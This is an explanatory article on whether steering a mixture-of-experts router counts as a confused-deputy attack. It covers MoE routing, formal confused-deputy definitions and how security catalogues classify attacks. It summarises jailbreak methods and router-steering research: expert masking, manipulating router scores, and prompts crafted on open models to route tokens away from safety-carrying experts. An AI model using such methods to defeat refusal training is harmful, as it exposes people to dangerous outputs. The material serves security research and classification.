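# Is Steering a Mixture-of-Experts Router a Confused-Deputy Attack?

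## How a mixture-of-experts model routes a prompt

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. A small learned function, the router, selects which experts to use. Since 2025, researchers have reported that changing these selections can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Can a prompt make the router select the wrong experts? If so, is that an example of the confused deputy, a long-known security failure in which a privileged program misuses its authority for someone who lacks it?

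Despite the name, an expert is a block of learned numbers. It has no identity, credentials or permissions, and nobody chose what it would be good at. Developers use the design because it reduces the computation needed to run a model. *Tying the Loop* (2026), a paper on sharing experts between layers, explains that it separates the total number of parameters from the computation used for each token. All the parameters still have to be in memory, since the next token may need any of them.

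### Inside one layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries each token through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. In a transformer, the architecture of every model discussed below, a layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of the current one. A feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. A dense model uses the whole of that network for every token. An MoE layer has many smaller feed-forward networks in its place, and works like this:

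1. The hidden state $x$ arrives from the attention part.
2. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
3. The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and drops the rest. This is top-$k$ selection.
4. Each selected expert transforms $x$. The others do no work for this token.
5. The layer multiplies each output by a weight that depends on the expert's score, adds the results together and passes the sum on.

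Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, a study of what faster serving does to refusal, write the whole layer in one line:

$$y(x) = g_s(x)\, f_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} w_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

Here $T_k(x)$ is the set of selected experts, $f_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $w_i(x)$ is its weight. In most of the models studied, the weights start from a softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Some models then rescale the weights of the selected experts so that these alone add up to one. Others, such as the small research model OLMoE, skip the rescaling, so the selected experts' weights add up to less than one.

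The first term of the equation, $g_s(x) f_s(x)$, comes from a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores. The gate $g_s$ equals one in many models and zero where there is no shared expert. Shared experts learn common knowledge so that the routed experts don't each have to. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean model, reports tests of several arrangements in which a single shared expert improved performance at the same speed. Steering the router cannot switch off the shared expert or attention.

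Kimi K3, a current Chinese model, follows the same steps with larger numbers. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running it efficiently, describes a router that turns a hidden state of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one per expert. Each expert has a correction that is the same for every token. The router adds it to the expert's score, then selects the 16 experts with the highest corrected scores. The weights come from the uncorrected scores, so the correction affects which experts are selected but has no direct effect on their weights. The correction is used for load balancing, discussed below.

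### A small change of score

If a layer has four experts whose scores for a token are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1, and the router selects two, it selects the first and second. After rescaling, the first has a weight of $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{1.5})$, or about 0.62, and the second has a weight of about 0.38.

Suppose that a slightly different prompt raises the third score by 0.2, to 1.6, and leaves the others unchanged. The third expert now outranks the second and replaces it entirely, with a weight of about 0.40. No value of the third score would make the layer use both the second and third experts.

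If the third score had started at 1.0, the same rise of 0.2 would have changed nothing, because with rescaled weights an unselected score has no effect on the output. Most small changes to an unselected score therefore have no effect, but one that moves it past the lowest selected score changes the output abruptly. In a dense layer, by contrast, a small change in input produces a small change in output.

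The swap matters less when the two experts are similar, and if they have learned much the same thing, the output barely changes. The router worked correctly both times, because all it does is select the two experts with the highest scores. The second choice can be called "wrong" only by a standard from outside the router.

Someone who writes a prompt also can't set the router's scores directly. The prompt changes the tokens, attention carries that change into the hidden states, and the router computes its scores from those states. Because attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens, a phrase added at the end of a request doesn't affect the routing of the tokens before it, but it can change the routing of later tokens, including those in the answer.

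### Hundreds of selections for every token

The toy layer makes two selections. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that appears in many studies of routing, as having 48 MoE layers that each select 8 of 128 experts. That makes 384 selections per token. A 100-token prompt therefore involves 38,400 selections before the first word of the answer, and each token of the answer adds another 384. Within one layer, there are about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight experts.

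Routing a prompt involves many small choices, rather than a single choice that sends the whole prompt to one expert. Expert 17 in one layer has no special connection with expert 17 in the next, and two neighbouring words may take quite different routes. When researchers report a routing shift, they mean a measured difference between two inputs, or two versions of a model, in how often experts are selected across these choices or in the scores the router gives them.

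Transformers have used routing for several years. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from Google's GShard through the Switch Transformer to Mixtral. GShard had more than 600 billion parameters and selected two experts per token, the Switch Transformer selected one, and Mixtral, an open model, had eight large experts per layer. With only a few large experts, several tended to learn the same general abilities. DeepSeekMoE, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead divided the layer into many narrow experts. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists the later DeepSeek models, Qwen, Kimi and GLM-5 among those that adopted this design.

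These include the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro led that group on December 3, 2026, with a score that the best proprietary models had reached 93 days earlier. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes as Kimi and describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. The table's figures for K3 come from Kimi's model card. Those for the other two models of 2026 come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers another Korean model. The selections per token are the product of two columns.

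| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per layer | Shared experts | Selections per token | Parameters active / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 384 | 3.3 billion / 30.5 billion |
| A.X K2 | 60 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 480 | 33 billion / 688 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 384 | 6 | 1 | 366 | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1,472 | 104 billion / 2.8 trillion |

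In the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule assigns experts by the token's identity alone, with no learned scores, so steering by rewording the rest of the prompt cannot change a token's experts in those layers. In the Pro model, the rule covers 18 of the 366 expert selections. The other 348 depend on the hidden state, and therefore on context.

The DeepSeek report also uses "expert" for complete models that the company trained separately on mathematics, coding and other fields. It then taught their abilities to a single model. Unlike those models, the experts inside a layer have no assigned subjects.

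### What load balancing does to the experts

Developers train the router and all the experts together, mostly to predict the next token. The error on each token is used to adjust the experts that processed it. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes how this can make an early imbalance grow. An expert that the router happens to favour early gets more tokens and stronger corrections, becomes more useful, and then gets even more tokens, while neglected experts learn so little that they become effectively inactive. In some layers of Motif 3, the balance collapsed despite countermeasures. The developers then copied the router settings from a stable neighbouring layer into each failed layer, and had no further collapse.

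Two common methods help keep tokens from piling up on a few experts. One adds a penalty during training when they do. The other adds a correction to each expert's score, as Kimi K3's router does, and training raises the correction for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones. DeepSeek-V4 relies mainly on such a correction, with a slight penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

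Kimi K3 sets its corrections by quantile balancing. If a layer has $E$ experts and selects $K$ for each token, perfect balance means that each expert serves a share $K/E$ of all tokens, which for K3 is 16 in 896, or about 1.8%. An expert with score $z$ is selected for a token when its score plus its correction $b$ reaches that token's threshold $\tau$, so $b$ must be at least $\tau - z$. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes how the method computes $\tau - z$ for every token in a large batch and sets $b$ at the value below which a share $K/E$ of the results fall. If the thresholds stay fixed, the expert then receives that share of the tokens.

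The quota doesn't depend on meaning, so the router sends some tokens to an expert because it had room, not because it suits them. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) shows how much this can mislead an observer. In Kimi-VL, an earlier model that handles images as well as text, 144 experts looked exclusive to images. The number fell to 53 when the researchers set the balancing correction to zero, so most of the apparent specialists were products of load balancing. Removing the exclusive experts lowered the model's test scores by at most two points.

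The experiment was about images, not safety, but the same inference applies here. When an expert is active more often on some kind of text, that is evidence about the router's scores and the balancing scheme. Only an intervention, such as switching the expert off, can show whether it does anything important for that text.

### Refusal, jailbreaks and attack success rate

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. After safety training, it usually refuses harmful requests. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual training methods: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning with rewards from human judgements, and preference optimisation, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

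Refusal is therefore a tendency for certain words to follow certain requests, spread over the model's parameters (unevenly across the experts, by some accounts). The model contains no list of forbidden topics and no step that checks a request against a rule. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of the response. If those tokens start to comply instead of refusing, the rest of the response tends to comply too.

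A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks target the opening words of the model's answer, for example by forbidding apologies or dictating how the answer must begin. Others wrap the request in a role play or bury it among unrelated tasks. None of these techniques was designed to target routers, and they also work on dense models. But any change to the prompt changes hidden states, which may also change the routes in an MoE model. A routing shift that accompanies a successful jailbreak could be the cause of its success or only a by-product.

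The usual measure of success is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests whose answers a judge, usually another language model, labels harmful. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues put 472 harmful requests to several MoE models, once with the normal number of experts and once with about two thirds of them, a common way to save time. On Qwen1.5-MoE, with a jailbreak that discourages refusal, the rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0% when the model ran three experts per layer instead of four. The 18.4-point increase is large, but the unmodified model had already answered nearly half of the requests, so the 65.0% figure alone would badly overstate the effect of running fewer experts.

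The result also depends on the judge. Two human annotators, who did not know which version had produced which answer, put the increase at 13.6 points instead of 18.4. The measurements are also somewhat noisy, since the rate moved by up to 2.75 points when the researchers reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order. Judges also differ in how they score answers that neither refuse nor help. A model with damaged routing may produce rambling or useless text, and a judge that counts every failure to refuse will record it as a successful attack. For these reasons, attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare, even when the models are the same.

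### Control of the model and control of the text

People with very different levels of access to a model can be said to "steer the router." Someone with internal access controls the running model and can read the router's scores, overwrite them, or switch off chosen experts (expert masking). Most early results rely on this kind of access. Liang and colleagues describe one method that alters the router's scores while the model runs, another that interferes with the experts themselves, and a third that turns refusals into harmful answers by manipulating a handful of routers.

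The other position is that of an ordinary chatbot user. *SafeStart* considers such a user, who sends harmful requests, perhaps inside a published jailbreak, and has no access to the weights, the routing or the server settings. Input-only steering means changing which experts are selected from this position, by changing only the prompt. Liang and colleagues call the prompt-only setting strictly harder, and the way routing works supports this. Someone with internal access can remove one expert in one layer and leave the rest alone, whereas a user has to find words whose effects, after passing through dozens of layers, push the right scores over the right thresholds. Any such words will also disturb many other selections along the way.

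Open-weight models complicate the division. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines them as models whose trained weights anyone may download and run, so in principle anyone can have internal access to a copy. In practice, hardware is the obstacle. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes at the four bits per weight given in its model card, whereas Qwen3-30B-A3B is small enough for an ordinary research group to run, which helps explain why so many experiments use models of that size. An attacker might also study the routing on a private copy and then send the resulting prompt to a company's hosted copy. Preparing that attack requires internal access, even though carrying it out requires only text, so a result obtained this way is weak evidence about what an attacker who has never seen the weights could do.

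Whoever runs the server also has internal access. In vLLM, a common serving program, an operator can reduce the number of experts by changing one line of configuration. The Qwen1.5-MoE result shows that an operator who does this only to gain speed can weaken refusal without intending an attack.

Steering a router could be a confused-deputy attack only if the attacker doesn't control the model, as when a user can only send text. People who mask experts on their own copy can already change it however they like, including by fine-tuning, so they don't need to trick the router.

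## What a confused deputy is

The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Norm Hardy tells it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier, with inessential details changed.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output to it.

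Tymshare wanted to know which features of the language people used, so it had the compiler keep statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, the file that held Tymshare's billing records. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

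Each program had worked as intended. Hardy argues that the code for debugging output was correct when Tymshare wrote it, and became wrong only when the company added the license for an unrelated purpose. To foresee the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Having the compiler check the file name would not have been an adequate fix. Refusing to write outside the customer's own directory would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Tymshare couldn't have included a check for SYSX in the original code because that name didn't exist yet, and some people had legitimate access to SYSX and might want their output there. Refusing to write to BILL would have protected only one of the sensitive files in SYSX, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

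Hardy blames the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, where authority means what a party is permitted to do, not what it is able to do. The compiler had the customer's authority, because a program runs with the permissions of whoever runs it, and it had Tymshare's through the license. It was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output. But it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file, so the operating system granted any request that either one allowed.

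Tymshare responded with a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. If the compiler asked to open BILL on the customer's authority, the request would fail and BILL would be protected. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there was no obvious way to extend the call to permissions that didn't concern files. The rules for opening a file were already hard to follow, and took fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

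### Access lists, ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler got the name of the file from the customer and the permission to write to it from Tymshare. The name BILL designates, or identifies, a file but carries no permission. Anyone who knows the name can pass it on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that separating designation from authority in this way leads to confused deputies.

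Their argument starts from a table of permissions. Each row is a principal, a party to which the system grants or denies rights, such as a user or a program. Each column is a resource, such as a file, and each cell lists what that principal may do with that resource. An access list is one column, such as the list of everyone who may write to BILL. A system can also store the table by rows, so that each principal holds a list of the resources it may use.

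Miller and colleagues call it a myth that the two arrangements are equivalent, a conclusion many people drew because both contain the same cells. The table shows who may do what at a given moment, but not how permissions change or how a program picks out a resource. An access list is kept with the resource and identifies principals, so a program needs something else, usually a name, to refer to the resource. An entry in a principal's own list can both refer to the resource and permit its use, and an entry that does both is called a capability.

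Systems with access lists usually rely on ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for anyone who is allowed through. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks for a file by name without presenting credentials, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

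Keys would help, because the compiler could use one key for its own records and a second key, supplied by the customer, for the debugging output. It would still have to choose the right key each time. A program that tries every key it has until one works can be confused as easily as a program with no keys.

A capability both identifies a file and grants authority to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability to STAT, and a customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability to the output file instead of its name. A customer who may not write to BILL has no such capability to supply. The compiler therefore no longer has to inspect file names or switch between its own authority and the customer's.

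Miller and colleagues claim that, as a result, one common kind of confused deputy, in which a malicious party designates a resource it has no right to use, "simply cannot occur". They don't claim that this makes programs correct, since no security model can prevent people from writing bad ones.

*ACLs Don't* (2009) argues more generally that access lists (ACLs) can't give correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the necessary information is lost as a request passes from one program to the next. At Tymshare, the operating system had a request from the compiler to open BILL, but no information that the name had come from a customer. The paper attributes cross-site request forgery, an attack on web applications, to the same error. In this attack, the deputy is the visitor's browser, which a malicious page causes to send a request to another site, such as the visitor's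 bank. The browser automatically attaches the data that proves the visitor has logged in, so the request looks like a genuine instruction from the bank's customer.

Newer cases involve smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. *Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of attacks that have caused millions of dollars in losses. A customer of a currency exchange supplies a payment function, which the exchange calls to collect the customer's money before it pays out the other currency. An attacker instead supplies the exchange's own payment function, so the exchange pays the attacker at the step where it should collect money. As with BILL, the attacker only has to name something the deputy is allowed to use. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term to language-model agents that use their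 own permissions to fetch data the user isn't allowed to see.

### A definition in four conditions

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a paper on how authority should pass from one service to the next, reduces the problem to four conditions. A privilege is a pair $(o, r)$ of an operation and a resource, such as writing to BILL. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$ such that:

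1. $U$ lacks the privilege: $(o, r) \notin \mathrm{Priv}(U)$.
2. $D$ has the privilege: $(o, r) \in \mathrm{Priv}(D)$.
3. $U$ sends a request to $D$.
4. As a consequence of the request, $D$ exercises the privilege.

Overwriting BILL meets all four conditions but, unfortunately, so does the ordinary use of STAT. A customer has no permission to write to STAT, but the compiler does, and running the compiler updates the statistics. A payment service that moves money when someone buys a book also meets the conditions, because the buyer has no authority over the banking system.

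Gallo therefore refines the definition later in the paper to depend on what the requester is entitled to cause, which can be more than the requester is allowed to do directly. For example, someone who buys a book is entitled to cause the payment. Gallo also excludes the deputy's own housekeeping, such as the compiler's statistics. Under the refined definition, a deputy is confused when a request leads it to apply its authority to a target the request designates, for an action the requester wasn't entitled to cause.

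This version gives the right answer for BILL, STAT and the payment, but only because it is clear in each case what the requester was entitled to cause. Someone has to decide that, and it can't be determined from a list of permissions. Gallo also leaves open how a system should recognise housekeeping. An attacker might get a deputy to treat an action caused by a request as its own housekeeping.

Gallo also proves that a system can't have all three of the following properties:

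- its permission checks ignore where a request came from;
- deputies may hold authority of their own alongside the authority that comes with a request;
- no deputy can be confused.

Suppose a deputy has permission to write to BILL and receives a request from someone who doesn't. If a check ignores the origin of the request and allows the deputy to write to BILL for its own work, it must also allow the deputy to write there for the requester. Since most services need some authority of their own, Gallo concludes that the check should take the origin into account.

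### A definition based on outcomes

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk instead define the attack in terms of what the adversary can change. Their definition doesn't mention requests or designation.

They use a tiny programming language in which every memory location is owned by a principal, and principals are ranked by trust. Code may write to a location only if it runs with the authority of a principal ranked at least as high as the owner. A program is a series of blocks, each running with some principal's authority. One block is blank, and the adversary may fill it with any code, which runs with the adversary's authority.

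Let $r$ be a location that the adversary would like to change. Let $F(c, r)$ be the final value in $r$ when the whole program runs with code $c$ in the blank, and let $A(d, r)$ be the final value when the adversary's code $d$ runs alone, from the same starting point. Counting only runs that finish, the program is free of confused-deputy attacks if

$$\forall c\;\forall r:\quad \bigl(\forall c'\;\; F(c', r) = F(c, r)\bigr)\;\lor\;\bigl(\exists d\;\; A(d, r) = F(c, r)\bigr)$$

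In words, for each location, either the adversary has no influence on the final value or the adversary could have put that value there directly. In the first case there is no attack, and in the second the adversary doesn't need a deputy. A confused-deputy attack therefore requires a location where the adversary influences the final value but could not have put that value there directly.

Here is the compiler in this language, where $!O$ means the contents of location $O$:

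$$(!O) := \mathrm{compile}(!S)$$

The adversary puts source code in $S$ and a reference to the output file in $O$. The compiler runs with the highest authority and writes the compiled program wherever $O$ points. Suppose the adversary makes $O$ point to a protected location $r$. The first clause fails because different source code would leave a different result in $r$. The second fails because the adversary can't write to $r$ on its own.

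Access control checks permission when the write happens, and the compiler has permission, so the attack succeeds. In the capability version of the language, code can't obtain a reference for writing to a location unless it has permission to write there, so the program stops when the adversary tries to put a reference to $r$ into $O$. Any reference that reaches $O$ points to a location the adversary could already write to.

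This definition is too strict for billing. If Tymshare charges more for a longer program, a customer who submits one changes the billing record, which the customer may not write to. Both clauses fail, even though billing is supposed to work this way. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a block as endorsed, meaning that its principal is knowingly acting on someone else's behalf. The definition then applies only to stretches of the program without endorsed blocks. In their full version of the compiler, the block that calculates the bill is endorsed but the block that writes the output isn't, so the attack on the output still counts.

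An endorsement counts under this definition even if it was unwise. A mistake in the billing formula that let customers reduce their bills to zero would be a serious flaw, but it wouldn't make the program a confused deputy. Two people can agree on everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is confused, because they disagree about what its owner meant to allow.

### An attack that names nothing

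In the compiler example, the adversary supplies the reference to the protected location. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation. They use "implicit designation" for cases in which the deputy already has the reference and the adversary influences how the deputy uses it. One of their examples is a privileged program that reads a true-or-false value from $A$, a location that the adversary can write to, and then writes a number to a protected location $H$:

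$$\text{if } !A \text{ then } H := 41 \text{ else } H := 42$$

$H$ ends up containing 41 if the adversary sets $A$ to true and 42 if the adversary sets it to false. The first clause fails because the adversary's choice affects the result. The second also fails because the adversary has no permission to write to $H$ (unless $H$ already contained the right number, in which case doing nothing would produce the same result). By this definition, the program is open to a confused-deputy attack, even though the adversary never named $H$ or held a reference to it.

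Capabilities don't prevent this. The privileged program's own code legitimately holds the capability to write to $H$, and the adversary supplies only a single truth value. No capability passes between them, so the system has no transfer to block.

The same is true when a privileged program copies a value from the adversary into a protected location, which Rajani and colleagues compare to SQL injection through a web server. They prove that capabilities stop every attack if no privileged block, apart from endorsed ones, contains a reference to a protected location that interests the adversary, and memory contains no such reference at the start. They admit that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

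The branching program may not be a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler used one authority where it should have used the other. The branching program has only one authority to write to $H$, and it writes to the location its author chose. The adversary affects only which number it writes. Under Gallo's refined definition, which requires the request to designate the target, the program wouldn't count as a confused deputy.

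Gallo's *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) drops that requirement. Its test is whether a request caused, by any route, a protected action for which the request carried no authority. The branching program can then count. The paper still keeps this definition separate from that of Rajani and colleagues. Gallo's rule restricts how authority passes from step to step, so it can allow an action influenced by untrusted data if every step leading to the action carried the authority for it. A strict information-flow rule would forbid the same action.

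The term therefore has a narrow sense, in which the attacker chooses the object, and a broad sense, in which any unauthorised influence on a protected object is enough. The broad sense covers many more programs and makes the confused deputy problem much more like the general problem of untrusted input.

### Tracking where values come from

Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking as a remedy for both kinds of attack. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that contributed to it. Before a write, it compares the labels with the rank of the location's owner and blocks the write if any contributing source ranks too low.

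This stops the attack on the compiler. The reference in $O$ comes from a location the adversary can write to, so it has a low label, and the compiler can't use it to write to a protected location.

The branch is harder to handle because the numbers 41 and 42 are part of the privileged program. They and the reference to $H$ have the highest label, so a system that tracks only the values themselves does not detect the attack. Full provenance tracking adds a label for the program's current position. It lowers this label to match the condition when the program enters a branch, and restores the earlier label when the program leaves. Since the condition came from $A$, the label is low throughout the branch, and the system blocks either write to $H$. Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents every attack in their language, with endorsed blocks exempt as before.

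The table compares four programs under each method. The last program has no adversary, and the code has enough authority to write to $H$.

| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking values only | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler writes where the adversary's reference points | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Privileged program copies the adversary's value to a protected location | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
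| Privileged program branches on the adversary's value | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped |
| Harmless program branches on a value from a less trusted location | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stopped |

Full tracking blocks the harmless program because a less trusted location influences a more trusted one, and the system can't detect that nobody is exploiting that influence. Full tracking is also much less efficient than tracking values alone.

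Ren and colleagues use a related method to protect the currency exchange. When the exchange calls a function supplied by a customer, it marks the call as coming from an untrusted context. The exchange's own payment function accepts only calls from trusted contexts, so it rejects this one. The check has to happen at the time of the call because the exchange can't rely on an attacker's description of the function. They define an attack as a call to a trusted function from a context less trusted than the function allows. They give a machine-checked proof that programs which pass their type checker are free of such attacks once the run-time checks are in place.

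### Tests for a candidate case

Security engineers also use quicker tests. Alan Karp (2019) suggested one in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, a mailing-list discussion among capability specialists. Alice calls Bob's service and names Carol's service as an argument. If Bob can't call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the system has a confused-deputy vulnerability. Another participant, Kevin Reid, noted that the test gives the wrong answer if Carol's service requires no permission. Mark Miller, of *Capability Myths Demolished*, called it a great heuristic but not a definition. One of the conditions William Leslie listed was that the call must not have been meant to give the caller limited access to the resource. This condition serves much the same purpose as endorsement.

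Specialists still disagree about borderline cases. *Is this a confused deputy?* (Karp, 2025) describes a case in which Alice asks Bob's service which of her files to update. Bob maliciously names the wrong file, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions. Karp saw the same flaw as in the compiler, since one party names a file and another writes to it. Gernot Heiser disagreed and called Bob a malicious trustee because Alice had trusted him with her data. Another participant thought Alice was responsible for checking instructions she had asked for. Karp suggested the term "rights confusion" for mistakes about whose permissions to use, to distinguish them from ordinary bugs such as returning 4 for 1 + 2.

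Despite these disagreements, the definitions have enough in common to give four tests for any candidate case, plus a fifth for the narrow sense:

1. **A rule denies the requester something.** There must be a particular action on a particular object that the requester has no permission to take. Being unable to do it isn't enough, and neither is someone's wish that it wouldn't happen.
2. **A different principal has the permission.** The deputy must hold authority that the requester lacks, and must hold it for some legitimate purpose.
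3. **The requester's input makes the difference.** With different input, the deputy would have treated the object differently, and the requester couldn't have produced the same result with their own permissions.
4. **Nobody with the right to approve this influence has done so.** This excludes delegation, endorsed actions and the deputy's own housekeeping.
5. **The input picks out the object.** In the narrow sense, the requester must designate the object, and the deputy must then use its own authority where it should have relied on the requester's.

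Overwriting BILL passes all five tests. The compiler's routine update of STAT passes the first three but fails the fourth, because Tymshare wanted customers' programs to affect the statistics. The branching program passes the first four but fails the fifth, so it is a confused deputy only in the broad sense.

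## What would make expert steering a separate attack class

The five tests can show whether an attack is a confused deputy, but not whether it is a new kind of attack. SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is a confused deputy in the broad sense, yet it has its own name and remedy. An attack on a router could fail all five tests and still differ enough from ordinary jailbreaks to need separate treatment. People who maintain security catalogues regularly decide whether to class an attack separately, though they don't all divide attacks in the same way.

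### What the catalogues sort by

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the American nonprofit MITRE, sorts its entries by the flaw that makes an attack possible. MITRE's *CWE Cross-section* explains that each entry describes a flaw using one or more of five dimensions: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. Broad entries use one or two dimensions and usually apply to any technology. The narrowest entries, called variants, use three to five and typically concern one language or technology.

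The confused deputy is CWE-441, one of the broad entries. As MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* defines it, a product forwards a request to an outside party without sufficiently preserving where the request came from, so the product appears to be the source. CVE Find's *CWE-441 Detail* (2006), which reproduces the full entry, gives three conditions for this to be a vulnerability:

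- the product has different access from the requester;
- the attacker can't make the request to the target directly;
- the attacker can create a request that the product doesn't explicitly intend to forward on the requester's behalf.

One example is a file server that connects to other machines on an attacker's instructions. The recommended remedy is to keep the requester's identity attached to the request all the way to the target.

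According to a note in the entry, the confused deputy could be considered a fundamental part of most vulnerabilities that require an active attacker. In SQL injection, for example, the program already has permission to use the database, and the attacker only gets it to do something unexpected there. If so, proving that router steering is a confused deputy would hardly distinguish it from other attacks. Under the entry's own guidance, analysts should look for a more specific entry before using this one.

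CWE also has a list for AI products. In version 4.20, from April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contains 17 weaknesses. Thirteen are ordinary software flaws that often turn up around AI, and CWE-441 isn't among them. The other four are specific to AI:

- failure to handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system;
- failure to check a generative model's output;
- prompts built so that the model can't tell user input from the developer's instructions;
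- settings that make a model produce too many erroneous or unexpected outputs.

None of the four is about expert routing. The last is the most similar to the case of the operator who runs fewer experts to save time, but it describes a mistake by whoever configures the model, and the attacker in input-only steering doesn't configure anything.

MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. Its two main levels are tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, the methods for reaching them (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). The catalogue grows quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025, and Vectra AI counts 84 in the November release, with more added in February 2026. Version 5.0.0 also introduced labels for how much evidence there is that a technique works. One of them, "Feasible", is for techniques shown to work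 in a research setting, so an attack on routing could enter ATLAS before anyone had used it outside a laboratory.

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, puts prompt injection (LLM01) first in its 2025 ranking of ten risks to applications built on language models, and treats jailbreaking as a form of it. In prompt injection, the model follows text as an instruction when it should treat that text as data. ATLAS also lists prompt injection as a technique, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) cites both entries for attacks hidden in the documents and emails an agent reads. MITRE (2026) chose prompt injection against organisations' chatbots for its first exercises imitating attacks on AI systems.

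The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the American standards agency, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Masking experts and sending a prompt would therefore fall into different categories even if they changed the same routes, because masking requires control of the model, while prompting requires only the ability to query it.

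Neither OWASP's ten risks nor NIST's main classes for generative models include expert routing, and MITRE's ATLAS techniques for jailbreaks and prompt injection apply to any architecture. This is only weak evidence that routing attacks aren't distinct, because NIST's taxonomy is older than most of the research on them and a list of ten risks has little room for architectural detail. MITRE also acknowledges that it is still hard to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them.

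CWE has since become better at recording partial differences between entries. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0, released on October 28, added 16 weaknesses and a way to state how two related entries differ. It also lets editors mark entries that overlap. An entry for routing could therefore be listed under a broader one and differ from it only in technology.

### A new attack surface, or another jailbreak

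Two papers from May 2026 argue that routing deserves separate attention. In *MISROUTER*, Fei, He and colleagues (2026) call the router "a new attack surface" and distinguish their setting from generic jailbreaks, which mainly target the safety of the model's output. Their attacker prepares a prompt on an open model and sends it to a hosted model of the same family. They argue that a prompt aimed at the router should transfer better than one aimed at the answer, because routing is a simpler decision. Writing an answer depends on many experts working together, so it varies more from model to model.

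*RouteHijack* (Xu, Belguith and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe behaviour, such as refusal, depends on a small number of experts in an MoE model but is spread across the network in a dense model. An attacker who can keep a prompt away from those experts therefore has a method of attack that doesn't exist for a dense model. The paper also argues that older automated attacks, which search for a phrase that makes a compliant opening more likely, work poorly on MoE models because the selection of experts changes in jumps. Both papers report higher attack success rates than methods aimed only at the output.

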